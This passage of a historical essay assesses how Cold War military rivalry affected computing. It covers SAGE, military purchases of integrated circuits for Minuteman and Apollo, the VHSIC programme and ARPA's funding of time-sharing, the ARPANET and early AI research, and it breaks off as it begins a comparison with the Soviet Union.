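SAGE was much less successful as a defence. Its first direction centre opened in 1958, a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik and showed how powerful its rockets had become. By 1963 ballistic missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat, which made SAGE's value questionable, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*. SAGE could not stop missiles, and its large above-ground centres could not withstand a nearby nuclear explosion, so a missile attack could have destroyed them before any bombers arrived.

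The Air Force nevertheless extended the approach, and in the late 1950s it began work on nearly two dozen command systems, most of them descended from SAGE (Volmar, 2018, *The Computer in the Garbage Can*). These projects needed engineers and programmers who might otherwise have worked on civilian machines. Experienced people were already scarce in 1952, when only four members of the 23-person group designing SAGE's computer had worked on Whirlwind, apart from the group's leader and one colleague.

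But there is little sign that SAGE delayed commercial computing. The first UNIVAC went to the Census Bureau in 1951. IBM announced the 650, a cheaper computer for businesses and universities, in 1953 and eventually produced almost 2,000 of them, during the years when SAGE dominated its computing revenue. UNIVAC's owner, Remington Rand, lost the SAGE contract to IBM, and IBM overtook it in commercial computing during the 1950s. If SAGE had seriously held IBM back, Remington Rand should have gained ground. IBM also had a strong sales force and many customers for its punched-card machines, so this comparison cannot show how much SAGE helped.

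UNIVAC was not a purely civilian alternative either, since two of its first three government orders were for the Air Force. As UNIVAC and the 650 show, civilian customers in the early 1950s mostly bought machines for accounts, statistics and scientific calculations, and did not need answers within seconds.

### Verdict on the four test questions

The Navy started Whirlwind because of the Second World War, but Forrester's engineers chose to turn it into a general-purpose computer. The project was then rescued and expanded into SAGE because of rivalry with the Soviet Union. The change in funding in March 1950 is unusually direct evidence that a rival's action affected a computer project. But rivalry alone did not determine the result, since the Soviet military built three unconnected warning and defence networks (Leese, 2023, *The Cold War Computer Arms Race*).

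Civilian work would probably have produced core memory only a year or two later, because Rajchman was already close. Wang's work is weaker evidence for this, since his laboratory was building a computer for the Air Force. Large real-time systems would have taken longer. Airlines wanted them, but were unlikely to pay for the years of experiments on memory, communications and software that had to come first. A delay of around five years seems plausible, though this is a judgement. Whirlwind's critics thought the project extravagant and lucky, while its admirers claimed a ten-year lead, which is too long for core memory and probably too long for real-time computing.

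The results spread quickly because much of the work was open. Forrester published his memory design in the Journal of Applied Physics in January 1951. MIT licensed it to IBM, UNIVAC, RCA and other companies, and earned $25 million in royalties from non-government sales.

SAGE diverted billions of dollars and many scarce engineers to a defence that was out of date when finished. Most of the money went on things other than advancing computers, so a civilian programme could probably have made the same advances for much less, but no civilian sponsor was offering to fund one in 1950.

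## Missile guidance and the integrated circuit

When SAGE's first direction centre opened in 1958, its valves were already out of date. Engineers were replacing valves with transistors, small pieces of semiconductor (a crystal such as germanium or silicon) in which one electric current controls another. That year an engineer in Texas built the first integrated circuit, or chip, which combines several transistors and other parts in one piece of semiconductor. In 1962 the American government bought essentially every chip that manufacturers shipped. But it had paid for little of the research behind the invention, so the case that it sped up computing rests mainly on its purchases.

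### Who paid for the transistor and the chip

Bell Laboratories invented the transistor in late 1947 with the telephone company's money. Its research director, Mervin Kelly, had realised by 1939 that telephone exchanges would eventually need electronic switches instead of relays. Grunwald and Flamm (1981), in *The Internationalization of Industry*, report that Bell received no military grant for semiconductor research until after the invention. Bell worried that the armed services would classify the transistor. According to Slomovic (1988), in *Anteing Up*, a RAND paper on the government's role in the chip industry, Bell told the armed services about it only a week before it told the public.

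The Second World War had still helped, because radar sets needed better detectors and the government paid 30 to 40 laboratories to study silicon and germanium. Bell's physicists built on the results. One of those laboratories, at Purdue University, kept its Army funding after the war. According to Mowery's *Federal policy and the development of semiconductors, computer hardware, and computer software*, an Army scientist later recalled that Purdue had probably been only six months behind Bell.

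The military began funding transistors soon after they were invented. By 1953 the Defense Department was funding trial production lines at five companies. It also wanted silicon transistors, because germanium ones failed at high temperatures. In the mid and late 1950s it paid about twice as much per device as civilian customers did. Texas Instruments brought out the first silicon transistor in 1954 and had no competitors for three years.

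On 28 August 1958, Jack Kilby, an engineer at Texas Instruments, demonstrated a working circuit made entirely from semiconductor parts. Two weeks later he showed one on a single bar of germanium. Kilby had realised that resistors and capacitors, which engineers normally made from other materials, could also be made from semiconductors. But he assembled his circuits by hand. Robert Noyce, at Fairchild Semiconductor in California, saw how to mass-produce them. Fairchild had recently developed the planar process, which forms transistors in a flat piece of silicon under a layer of insulating oxide. Noyce proposed connecting the parts with a thin film of metal laid over the oxide, and filed for a patent in July 1959.

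Slomovic says Kilby worked without government funding, while Mowery says the military paid for little of his research. Neither credits the military with Noyce's invention, and Slomovic quotes a 1977 MIT study that found almost none of the major semiconductor advances came directly from defence-sponsored projects. But Texas Instruments apparently had only military customers in mind for Kilby's circuit. Mowery compares the prospect of large military orders to a prize, because it led the company to risk its own money. As with IBM's 701, records of research grants would not show this influence.

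### What the armed services tried instead

The armed services wanted electronics that were smaller and, above all, more reliable. Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, a 1965 history, reports that the number of active electronic components in a bomber rose twelvefold between the B-17 of the Second World War and the B-58 of the 1950s. Complex equipment sometimes failed within minutes.

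The reason is simple arithmetic. If a machine needs all of its N parts, and each has a probability p of surviving a mission, the machine survives with probability

p × p × … × p = pᴺ.

In 1961 Texas Instruments built a demonstration computer for the Air Force in which 587 chips did the work of 8,500 ordinary components, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. If each part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, a machine with 8,500 parts has a 43 percent chance of surviving (0.9999⁸⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.43), while one with 587 parts has a 94 percent chance. This comparison assumes that a chip is as reliable as a single transistor, an assumption that manufacturers' tests in the 1960s supported.

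Each service had already chosen its own way to shrink electronics, and none of them had chosen the integrated circuit.

| Project | Main sponsor | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkertoy, 1950–53 | Navy | Machines stacked small parts into a block with a valve on top | Worked, but transistors made it obsolete; cost about $5 million |
| Micro-Module, 1957–63 | Army | Similar stacks, with transistors | More reliable, but still full of separate parts and joints; cost $26 million |
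| Thin-film circuits, late 1950s | Navy and Army | Resistors and capacitors laid down as films, with transistors attached afterwards | Small, but the transistors remained separate |
| Molecular electronics, late 1950s | Air Force | One block of material that did a circuit's whole job without distinct parts | A vague goal; the Air Force also began funding chips |

The Air Force's idea, molecular electronics, was the closest to the chip but the least practical, because nobody knew how to design a block of material without recognisable transistors or resistors. Kilby's circuit kept the familiar parts. The Air Force continued with molecular electronics but also gave Texas Instruments $1.15 million to develop silicon circuits for specific jobs. Its willingness to back a rival approach was probably more useful than any of the services' own designs.

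In the foreword to the Air Force history, General Bernard Schriever credits the chip's "birth and explosive growth" to Pentagon policy, Air Force management and a spirited response from industry. The funding records contradict his claim about the chip's birth, but the purchases support his claim about its growth much better.

### Minuteman II and the Apollo guidance computer

A missile carries its guidance computer, so a heavier computer leaves less weight for fuel or the warhead. The computer also has to survive launch and work without anyone to repair it. The Air Force had used separate transistors in Minuteman I, its first solid-fuelled intercontinental missile. For Minuteman II it chose integrated circuits, and in the autumn of 1962 Texas Instruments won the contract to develop 13 custom designs for the guidance system. The Computer History Museum's *ICs Rocket to Success* shows that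 one circuit board in Minuteman II replaced several from Minuteman I.

The Apollo guidance computer, which steered astronauts to the Moon and controlled their landing, had similar limits on weight and repairs. Its designers at MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory first tried to meet them without chips, by combining transistors with magnetic cores. In 1962 that version filled six refrigerator-sized cabinets, according to the Computer History Museum's *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon*. Eldon Hall, who led the design, had followed Texas Instruments' circuits but found their progress disappointing. The laboratory chose a Fairchild chip instead in 1962. Each computer used about 4,000 chips, according to the Computer History Museum (2017).

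Fairchild's chip was a three-input NOR gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 0. Engineers can build any logical operation from such gates. For example, a gate whose inputs are all A outputs NOT A, and a gate whose inputs are NOT A and NOT B outputs 1 only when A and B are both 1. MIT could therefore order thousands of copies of one standard part, which was equally useful in a business computer. The custom Minuteman circuits were harder to reuse in other products, but Texas Instruments learned how to manufacture chips in quantity by making them.

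Minuteman II clearly came from fear of Soviet missiles. Apollo is harder to classify. NASA was a civilian agency racing the Soviet Union to the Moon, mainly for prestige, although MIT's computer for Apollo grew out of an earlier study for the Air Force. Apollo was the largest buyer of chips at first, but Minuteman had overtaken it by 1965, when the missile's guidance contractor bought $16 million worth. Some of the early demand for chips therefore came from non-military rivalry between states.

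### Who bought chips, and at what price

The purchase figures, which Slomovic takes from the economist John Tilton, cover NASA and other agencies as well as the Defense Department. The government figures for 1962 to 1964 are estimates.

| Year | Total chip shipments | Shipments to the government | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% |
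| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

Many of the first chips cost over $100 each. Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965) put the average price at about $20 in 1963 and projected $1 by 1970. When the article appeared, some simple industrial circuits already sold for a dollar. The article also put the military's share of 1964 sales at only 65 percent, so the early figures are rough, but both sets show the government as the main customer.

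Prices could fall this fast because manufacturers were learning to get more working chips from each wafer, the thin disc of silicon on which many chips are made at once. Slomovic gives typical figures of 9 percent of chips working at the end of production for a new design and 26 percent for a mature one. If a wafer costs the same to process, that improvement alone cuts the cost of each working chip by almost two thirds.

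Tilton found that production costs for early semiconductor devices fell by 20 to 30 percent each time the total number ever made doubled. If C is the cost at the start, r is the fraction saved at each doubling and d is the number of doublings, the new cost is

C × (1 − r)ᵈ.

Take an invented chip that costs $40 to make after the first 10,000, with r = 0.25:

| Total made so far | Cost of the next chip |
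|---|---|
| 10,000 | $40.00 |
| 20,000 | $30.00 |
| 40,000 | $22.50 |
| 80,000 | $16.88 |
| 160,000 | $12.66 |
| 320,000 | $9.49 |

If computer makers will pay no more than $10 per chip, they won't buy any until the manufacturer has made nearly 300,000, so another buyer has to pay for those. A missile programme that buys them at cost spends about $4.1 million. Computer makers would have paid $2.7 million for the same chips at $10 each, so the programme's contribution is the $1.4 million difference, plus buying the chips years earlier.

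A confident manufacturer could have covered that $1.4 million itself by selling at a loss until its costs came down. But in 1962 it would not have known how fast they would fall, and competitors could have copied much of what it learned. Government orders removed most of this risk.

By the end of 1964, the government had bought $54 million of the $61 million worth of chips that manufacturers had shipped. Without those orders, total output would have been about one ninth as large, which is three fewer doublings. If the price fell 25 percent with each doubling, chips would have cost about two and a half times as much. This is a rough estimate because it uses dollars to measure the number of chips, which overstates the government's share if the government paid more per chip. It also leaves out the further drop in civilian purchases at the higher price, which would make the effect larger.

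### How soon computer makers would have bought them

Computer companies were the obvious civilian customers. According to Grunwald and Flamm, IBM was probably the largest customer of every American semiconductor company by the early 1960s, with Minuteman second. Failures also multiplied in large computers as they did in bombers. A civilian market for some kind of compact, reliable circuit would therefore have developed without the missile programmes.

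IBM considered integrated circuits for System/360, the family of computers it announced in 1964, but chose hybrid circuits, which attached separately made transistors to a base that carried the other parts. It made that choice in 1961, before the large government orders for chips began, so the decision doesn't show how IBM would have judged the cheaper chips that followed. Still, hybrids gave computer makers a workable alternative, which would have made their need for cheap chips less urgent.

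In May 1964 Fairchild cut the price of some chips from $25 to $5. Electronics (1964) collected the industry's explanations. Noyce said there were too many companies in the business and that it was time to "put up or shut up". Motorola had planned its own cut for about a month later. Texas Instruments and Hughes Aircraft said that Fairchild was dumping chips that had failed government tests. Fairchild replied that its cheap industrial chips differed from the military ones only in the temperature range they could withstand.

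Learning alone can hardly explain the cut. If costs fall 25 percent each time total output doubles, output must rise almost fiftyfold before costs fall to a fifth. Either Fairchild had been charging the government far more than the chips cost, or it was setting prices for orders it did not yet have. Civilian customers bought about $6 million worth of chips in 1964, $22 million in 1965 and $70 million in 1966, so Fairchild seems to have anticipated the civilian market by a year or two. If its rivals were right about the failed chips, the military also helped by paying for production runs whose rejects were good enough for office use.

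By late 1965, manufacturers could buy a Fairchild chip with four transistors and six resistors for 99 cents. The same parts cost $1.50 separately and about $6 once wired and packaged. At that price, civilian customers had a reason to buy chips even when weight didn't matter. Electronics World predicted that sales would eventually split evenly between military and civilian customers, and they did within about a year.

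Without the government's orders, IBM and its competitors would probably have used hybrid circuits and separate transistors for more years, then switched to chips when they designed their next machines. IBM made its choice too early to help much in setting an exact date, but a delay of three to five years for cheap chips seems reasonable. Slomovic suggests that government intervention brought the industry forward by a few years at most. Ruttan's estimate of ten years for the planar integrated circuit is higher partly because his scenario also removes the Second World War, and with it the radar research on silicon and germanium.

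Britain's experience suggests that purchases mattered more than ideas. Geoffrey Dummer, who worked at a British military radar laboratory, described electronic equipment "in a solid block with no connecting wires" in 1952, six years before Kilby built an integrated circuit. But Britain was cutting back its missile and space programmes in the late 1950s, while the United States was expanding its own. British research contracts also put less emphasis on developing products, and British firms did not get comparable orders.

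### The Very High Speed Integrated Circuits programme

Military and aerospace customers accounted for half of American semiconductor sales in 1960 and only 10 percent in 1979. Companies increasingly designed chips for computers, calculators and cars. Intel introduced the microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processor on one chip, in 1971. *The Microcomputer* (Kleiman, 1975), a study for DARPA, traces it to demand from calculator makers rather than military funding. Weapons took so long to develop that their chips were often behind commercial ones by the time the weapons entered service. The armed forces also needed chips that could withstand extreme temperatures and radiation, and wanted suppliers to keep making them for decades.

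The Pentagon responded with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) programme, which began selecting contractors in 1980. The first phase aimed for chips five times better than the best in any laboratory, with features 1.25 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) wide. The second aimed for another twentyfold improvement and 0.5-micron features. In the *Final Report of the Task Force on Very High Speed Integrated Circuits*, the head of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon and produced the report, ranked VHSIC among the department's two or three most important technology programmes.

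Mowery reports that the programme grew from six years and slightly over $200 million to ten years and nearly $900 million, and still failed to meet its objectives. Slomovic, writing while it was under way, was more positive about the technology. All six first-phase contractors delivered working chips, though only IBM, which had promised just one design, was on time. But by 1988 only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving circuit cards that used the chips, because managers of weapons programmes did not want to risk expensive, untried parts.

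Commercial companies were meanwhile making similar progress. Intel refused to join VHSIC and by late 1988 was preparing the 80486, a processor with over a million transistors and features one micron wide. General Electric dropped out after the opening studies, paid for its own version, and was running about a year behind the VHSIC schedule. This gap is an unusually direct measure of how much the programme sped up development, and it suggests that the effect on chips in general was very small.

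The learning curve explains part of the difference from the 1960s. If military customers buy 10 percent of all chips, removing them raises costs by only about 4 or 5 percent, whereas removing them in 1964 would have raised costs by a factor of two and a half. By then, civilian orders were large enough to push costs down by themselves. In the 1970s, the price per bit of one type of memory chip fell by 32 percent with each doubling of output, even though the military was a minor customer.

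VHSIC also lacked a committed buyer. The Minuteman II and Apollo programs had chosen chips for particular machines and then had to make them work, whereas VHSIC paid companies to develop chips and then looked for weapons that could use them. The Pentagon also restricted civilian use of the results because it feared that the Soviet Union would copy them. Such restrictions had cost companies little when the government was their only customer, but in the 1980s they threatened the much larger civilian business, and Intel gave them as a reason for not taking part.

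### The four test questions for chips

Military rivalry helped motivate Kilby's work on the integrated circuit and was the main reason for the Minuteman orders, but it did not cause the invention of the transistor. Apollo's orders came from a rivalry that was only partly military. The VHSIC program was also a response to the Soviet Union, since American planners relied on better electronics to offset larger Soviet forces.

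Civilians already had the transistor in 1947. Without military demand, they would probably have had cheap integrated circuits three to five years later than they did. The chips of the 1980s would have arrived about a year later at most without VHSIC, the Defense Department's program to develop high-speed chips.

Early semiconductor technology spread unusually well, partly because of the military. The Pentagon paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings of a Bell transistor symposium, and its demand for second suppliers made chip companies share designs and manufacturing methods. An antitrust settlement in 1956 also required Bell's owner, AT&T, to license its transistor patents cheaply. New companies benefited most from military purchases. In 1959 they received 22 percent of federal semiconductor research contracts but made 63 percent of the industry's sales.

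Little evidence suggests that the orders of the 1960s displaced better civilian work, since the orders were for products that civilians soon wanted. The Micro-Module and similar projects wasted some money and engineering time. The VHSIC program displaced more, because its contractors put in about $300 million of their own money and some of their best designers. The Pentagon's Advisory Group on Electron Devices (1992) also found that the program had absorbed virtually all the department's money for silicon research in the 1980s.

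## ARPA's computing office: time-sharing, networks and early AI research

The Air Force bought chips for a particular missile, but ARPA's money for computing research was seldom tied to a weapon and went mostly to civilians at universities. That makes it harder to say how much of the result was due to military rivalry.

Rivalry created ARPA. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. When Neil McElroy became US defence secretary five days later, the Army and the Air Force were each claiming outer space for themselves. President Eisenhower was already angry about the services' duplicate missile programmes. McElroy proposed a single agency to research "the vast weapon systems of the future", and ARPA opened in February 1958 over the services' objections. Van Atta (2008) describes its mission as keeping the United States ahead in military technology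 and preventing surprises from its adversaries.

ARPA received $520 million for its first full year, mostly for space projects. NASA and the armed services soon took over those projects, and by 1961 the agency's budget had fallen to $215 million and it was looking for new work.

Computing came to ARPA partly by accident. The Air Force no longer needed the AN/FSQ-32, a large computer it had ordered as a backup for SAGE. The System Development Corporation, which wrote SAGE's software, was running short of Air Force contracts. In June 1961 the Pentagon handed both problems to ARPA, with $5.8 million for research on "command and control", the means by which commanders gather information and send orders. There was also a strategic motive, as the Kennedy administration was pressing for better command and control, according to *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003).

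### Licklider's office

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist, took charge of ARPA's computing programme in October 1962, and it soon became the Information Processing Techniques Office. He had advised Lincoln Laboratory during the SAGE years and then worked at Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), an acoustics firm that had moved into computing. In a 1960 essay, he had argued that people would think better in partnership with a computer that responded immediately.

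Eight of the first nine organisations that Licklider funded were working on time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. The Pentagon had not asked for this, and Kita points out that the 1961 study behind the office never mentioned time-sharing. "It really wasn't a command and control research program," Licklider said later, though he believed that commanders would eventually need the same technology as everyone else. Norberg (1997), in *DARPA's IPTO had Formidable Reputation*, describes a more military purpose, saying that the office chose its programmes to solve bottlenecks in command and control. The list of grants fits Licklider's account better for his own term, which ended in 1964.

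| Fiscal year | Computing office | All of ARPA | Office's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $5.8 million | $186 million | 3% |
| 1963 | $9 million | $250 million | 4% |
| 1965 | $14 million | $278 million | 5% |
| 1971 | $29 million | $209 million | 14% |
| 1972 | almost $35 million | $207 million | 17% |

Licklider asked colleagues where the best computer centres were, then set up a few large contracts and many small ones. The largest, Project MAC at MIT, soon received about $3 million a year. The historian Thomas Haigh notes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that ARPA held no formal competitions and did not require specific results. Licklider had taught at MIT and later returned to run Project MAC, which Haigh calls a little too cosy by modern standards.

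So much discretion could also misdirect research. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wanted a local computer for his experiments with screens. Licklider told him to connect instead to the AN/FSQ-32, a shared computer hundreds of miles away. Engelbart remembered that first year as very unproductive.

### How time-sharing works

In the early 1960s, most programmers handed in a stack of punched cards and came back hours later for the results. The computer ran the jobs one after another, so a single typing mistake could delay a programmer by half a day. But a large computer was too expensive to sit idle while one person thought about what to type next.

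A time-sharing computer gives each user a short turn, or slice. When the slice ends, a clock interrupts the processor. A supervising program saves the user's place, loads the next user's work and resumes it where it stopped. The hardware also has to keep each user's program from overwriting the others.

Suppose a user thinks for 29.5 seconds between commands and each command needs half a second of processor time. That user keeps the processor busy for half a second in every 30, so one machine could in principle serve up to 60 such users. Suppose also that five people want the processor at once and one of them is running a ten-minute calculation. If the machine finished each job before starting the next, a half-second command could wait ten minutes. If it instead gives each person a tenth of a second in turn, the command needs five turns. Each round of turns takes half a second, so the answer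 arrives within 2.5 seconds, though the long calculation finishes later.

Very short slices waste time, because the computer has to do some work at every change of user. If a slice lasts q seconds and the change takes s seconds, the useful share of the processor's time is

q / (q + s).

If switching between users takes 0.02 seconds, time slices of 0.1 seconds leave 83 percent of the time for users, and slices of 0.02 seconds leave only half. Switching was slow on early machines because they often had to copy one user's program out of main memory and another's in.

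MIT had a time-sharing system before ARPA funded its work. Fernando Corbató demonstrated the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS) there in November 1961, eleven months before Licklider took office. The National Research Council credits the National Science Foundation with sponsoring the early work. At BBN, Licklider and others had built a small system that served two users and later five. Dartmouth College had a system running by 1964, also with National Science Foundation money, and General Electric turned it into a commercial service.

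ARPA paid for a much bigger version. Under Project MAC, CTSS served dozens of people at once, and MIT's researchers came to depend on it daily. The contract for CTSS's successor, Multics, also put pressure on manufacturers. IBM lost the contract to General Electric in 1964 and soon offered Lincoln Laboratory a time-sharing machine. Licklider's successor, Ivan Sutherland, thought IBM had been planning for time-sharing for several years, but doubted that its managers had considered it important until they lost. Multics cost more than planned, and Licklider admitted that it came close to being a fiasco.

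Licklider said he did not know when time-sharing would have arrived without ARPA. The Dartmouth system suggests it would not have taken long. ARPA probably brought large time-sharing systems forward by two or three years.

### Packet switching and the ARPANET

In April 1963 Licklider sent his researchers a memo about linking their computers, addressed to the "Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network". According to *Networking*, from History of Computer Communications, he put the idea off because time-sharing would take all the resources he had. Robert Taylor, the office's third director, took up the idea in 1966. At the Pentagon, he had separate terminals for computers at MIT, Berkeley and Santa Monica. Taylor obtained $1 million and hired Lawrence Roberts from Lincoln Laboratory to run the project. Roberts had noticed that laboratories kept copying one another's software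 because they could not use it remotely.

A telephone call reserves a line from end to end for as long as it lasts. That is wasteful for someone who sends a line of text and then thinks for half a minute. Packet switching lets many users take turns on the line, much as time-sharing lets them take turns on a processor. On the ARPANET it worked like this:

1. A computer passed its message to a small switching computer at the same site.
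2. The switch cut the message into packets of up to about 1,000 bits. It labelled each with its destination and its place in the message, and added extra bits for detecting errors.
3. Each switch on the way stored the packet, checked it and sent it along whichever line promised the shortest delay. It kept a copy until the next switch confirmed receipt.
4. The last switch put the packets back in order and delivered the message.

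Cutting up a message also gets it there sooner. Take a message of L bits that has to cross h lines, each carrying R bits a second. If every switch must receive the whole message before sending it on, the journey takes h × L/R seconds. For 8,000 bits and three lines at the ARPANET's 50,000 bits a second, that is 0.48 seconds. If the sender splits the message into P equal packets, the first can cross the second line while the next crosses the first line, and the time falls to

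(P + h − 1) × L / (P × R).

With eight packets the result is 0.2 seconds, ignoring the labels and the time spent in the switches.

Two people had worked out the method before Roberts adopted it, only one of them for a military purpose. Paul Baran, at the Air Force's research organisation RAND, wanted military orders to get through after a nuclear attack. In studies published in 1964, he proposed a network without central exchanges, in which each switch had links to several neighbours and messages could travel around destroyed switches. His simulations showed that three or four times the minimum number of links would keep most of the surviving switches in contact even after heavy damage, but the network was never built.

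Donald Davies, at Britain's civilian National Physical Laboratory, independently reached a similar design in 1965 and gave packets their name. He wanted to let people use distant computers interactively. Roberts learned of both men's work in detail in 1967, after his own planning had begun.

Roberts's stated purpose for the ARPANET was to share computers and software, and the first four sites, which joined in late 1969, were three universities and the Stanford Research Institute. Living Internet instead repeats a popular story that ARPA's computing office set out to build a survivable network joining the Pentagon to other military headquarters. Fear of a Soviet attack led to Baran's design, but it did not lead directly to the ARPANET.

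### Networks without ARPA

Davies proposed a national network for Britain, but the Post Office did not pay for one. His laboratory had built a working packet network on its own site by about 1970. This is good evidence that packet switching would have appeared without ARPA, though not perfect, because Davies had visited American time-sharing projects, including MIT's, shortly before he had the idea.

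Companies were building networks too. Around 1970 the airline cooperative SITA and the time-sharing company Tymshare set up networks that sent data in blocks over shared lines. These mostly connected terminals to their owners' computers, whereas the ARPANET connected different makes of computer belonging to many organisations. But AT&T, which ran most American telephone lines, had resisted Baran's design, and in the early 1970s it declined to take over the ARPANET.

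Roberts later judged that computer networks first made economic sense in 1969. Without ARPA, he thought, people would have recognised the need for them in about 1972 and had nothing ready to meet it. He was defending his own project, but the dates of the commercial networks fit his account. His account also fits the argument in *ARPA and SCI* that such an agency does best when it "surfs", quickly exploiting a technology that has just matured.

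Without ARPA, an open network of different kinds of computers would probably have come three to six years later. Ruttan's estimate of 23 years for the network's switching computers seems far too long.

### AI and the demand for military relevance

The National Academies trace the idea of artificial intelligence to the private sector, and the Rockefeller Foundation paid for the 1956 meeting that launched the field. But the field's growth depended largely on public money, most of it from the Defense Department. Haigh reports that in the 1960s ARPA was said to spend more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mainly at MIT and Stanford. An early result was DENDRAL, a Stanford program that used rules from chemists to work out the structure of molecules. Companies began to build similar rule-based systems in the mid-1970s.

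During the Vietnam War, some senators thought the Pentagon had too much influence over universities. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 barred the Defense Department from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Congress softened the wording a year later and then dropped it. The department found that about 4 percent of its projects failed the amendment's test, and none of those belonged to ARPA. But Eberhardt Rechtin, ARPA's director at the time, thought the damage was permanent because officials had learned to avoid research whose use was not obvious.

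Computing suffered less than other subjects. ARPA's budget for materials science fell from $27 million in 1967 to about $15 million in 1970, while the computing office's grew from about $15 million to $25 million. Defence officials took it for granted that computers were useful, but they increasingly wanted projects that would produce a working system. One was ILLIAC IV, a computer at the University of Illinois designed to work on many parts of a calculation at once. Its expected cost was $21 million in 1967, but by the end of 1974 the cost was $27 million for a machine with a quarter of the planned processing units.

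The larger change came under George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975. The office's earlier directors had looked for "a contribution to the country which included a contribution to the military", according to its historians, quoted in Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. Heilmeier interpreted military usefulness more narrowly. When Licklider left after a second term in charge of the office, Heilmeier replaced him with an Army colonel. According to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, the office then focused on command and control again, and universities received a smaller share of the money.

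### The speech-understanding programme, 1971–1976

ARPA's speech programme shows the effect firmer targets could have. In 1971 a committee under Allen Newell, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, set a five-year goal of building a system that could understand connected speech from several cooperative speakers in a quiet room, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words. The system had to misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of sentences. It also had to process speech within a few times its length, on a computer that could carry out 100 million instructions a second, much faster than the researchers' own machines.

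| System | Builder | Words | Sentences misunderstood | Instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Carnegie Mellon | 1,011 | 5% | 28 million |
| Hearsay-II | Carnegie Mellon | 1,011 | 9% or 26%, depending on the grammar | 85 million |
| HWIM | BBN | 1,097 | 56% | 500 million |
| SDC system | System Development Corporation | 1,000 | 76% | 92 million |

Harpy clearly met the goal. It combined every sentence it could accept, and the ways of pronouncing each word, into one large network. As it processed speech, it followed the most promising paths through the network and dropped the rest.

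It also had an easier task than its 1,011-word vocabulary suggests, because its artificial grammar allowed an average of only about 33 words at each point. A five-word sentence therefore had roughly 33⁵, or 39 million, possible forms, compared with about 10¹⁵ if any word could have followed any other. BBN's grammar allowed about 196 words at each point, so the error rates in the table are not a fair ranking of the methods.

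Harpy was still too slow to use. It ran on a computer that carried out about 0.4 million instructions a second, and it needed more than a minute to process each second of speech. The researchers proposed a follow-on programme, but DARPA turned it down and the work ended in 1976. The agency returned to speech research on a large scale only in the 1980s, as part of Strategic Computing. IBM had started its own speech group in 1972 and continued in the meantime, so the gap probably set back university research more than the technology.

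The targets helped because they let ARPA compare four systems and showed how well a search through a single network could work. Researchers, not officers, had written them. The cancellation did harm because it broke up teams just after one of them had succeeded. But civilian funders could be impatient too. In 1973 Britain's civilian Science Research Council published a report by the mathematician James Lighthill, which it had commissioned to justify withdrawing funding from the country's leading AI laboratory.

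AI as a whole also did not shrink when DARPA became stricter. Haigh found that membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Membership measures interest rather than research quality, and he accepts that the few laboratories with large DARPA contracts may have suffered.

### Civilian science on a defence budget

Haigh calls the founders of AI "brilliant boondogglers" who spent a little Cold War money on their own obsessions. John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, visited the Soviet Union five times in the 1960s. Marvin Minsky, his counterpart at MIT, reportedly thought that Defense Department money did less intellectual harm than money from the Commerce or Education departments would have. If the founders' work was civilian science, a civilian agency could have funded it.

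No civilian agency was likely to pay as much as ARPA. The National Science Foundation helped start time-sharing at MIT and Dartmouth, but Haigh notes that it made few grants for computing research in the 1950s and 1960s. The foundation's budget also owed a good deal to Cold War rivalry, since it more than tripled in the year after Sputnik.

Military competition explains the size of the office's budget much better than it explains how the office used the money. The original plan for the AN/FSQ-32 included war games and a laboratory for command systems. With the same money and Soviet threat, a director without Licklider's interests might have carried out that plan and done little for general-purpose computing.

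### Cause, timing, spread and displacement

Because it was competing with the Soviet Union, the United States created ARPA and gave it money to spend freely. The directors and researchers of ARPA's computing office chose to pursue time-sharing, the ARPANET and most of the AI research for their own reasons, so the competition was only an indirect cause of that work.

Without ARPA, civilians would probably have had large time-sharing systems two or three years later than they did, and general computer networks three to six years later. The delay to AI is harder to estimate. The field would have been much smaller in the 1960s and 1970s, but it produced little of practical use in those years, so the delay would have mattered mainly to later research.

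The results spread widely because the researchers published openly and trained students. The National Research Council counts 6 university departments of computer science and engineering in the United States in 1965 and 56 in 1975. The ARPANET was harder to pass on. ARPA had hoped to give it to a private operator but handed it to the Defense Communications Agency in 1975.

The office's budget was too small to draw many people away from civilian computing. Its main drawback was that a few directors' preferences decided what the leading laboratories worked on. Concern about this concentration of influence persisted, and The Scientist's *Does DOD Funding Skew Computer Science Research?* describes a report by computer scientists who welcomed a nearly tenfold rise in federal support since 1976 but feared the effects of the Pentagon's very large share.

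## The Soviet Union: the same rivalry, a different result

SAGE, Minuteman and ARPA all came from American fear of the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders feared American bombers and missiles in much the same way. They caught up in nuclear weapons and competed in space until the mid-1960s, but the Soviet Union was far behind in computers. Bodrova and Kalinov report in *On the Fate of Computing Equipment Production and Automated Control Systems Creation* that it had 1,470 computers in use in 1967, while the United States had more than 40,000. This suggests that rivalry and a large military budget were not enough to bring general-purpose computing forward.

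### Fast computers, but very few of them

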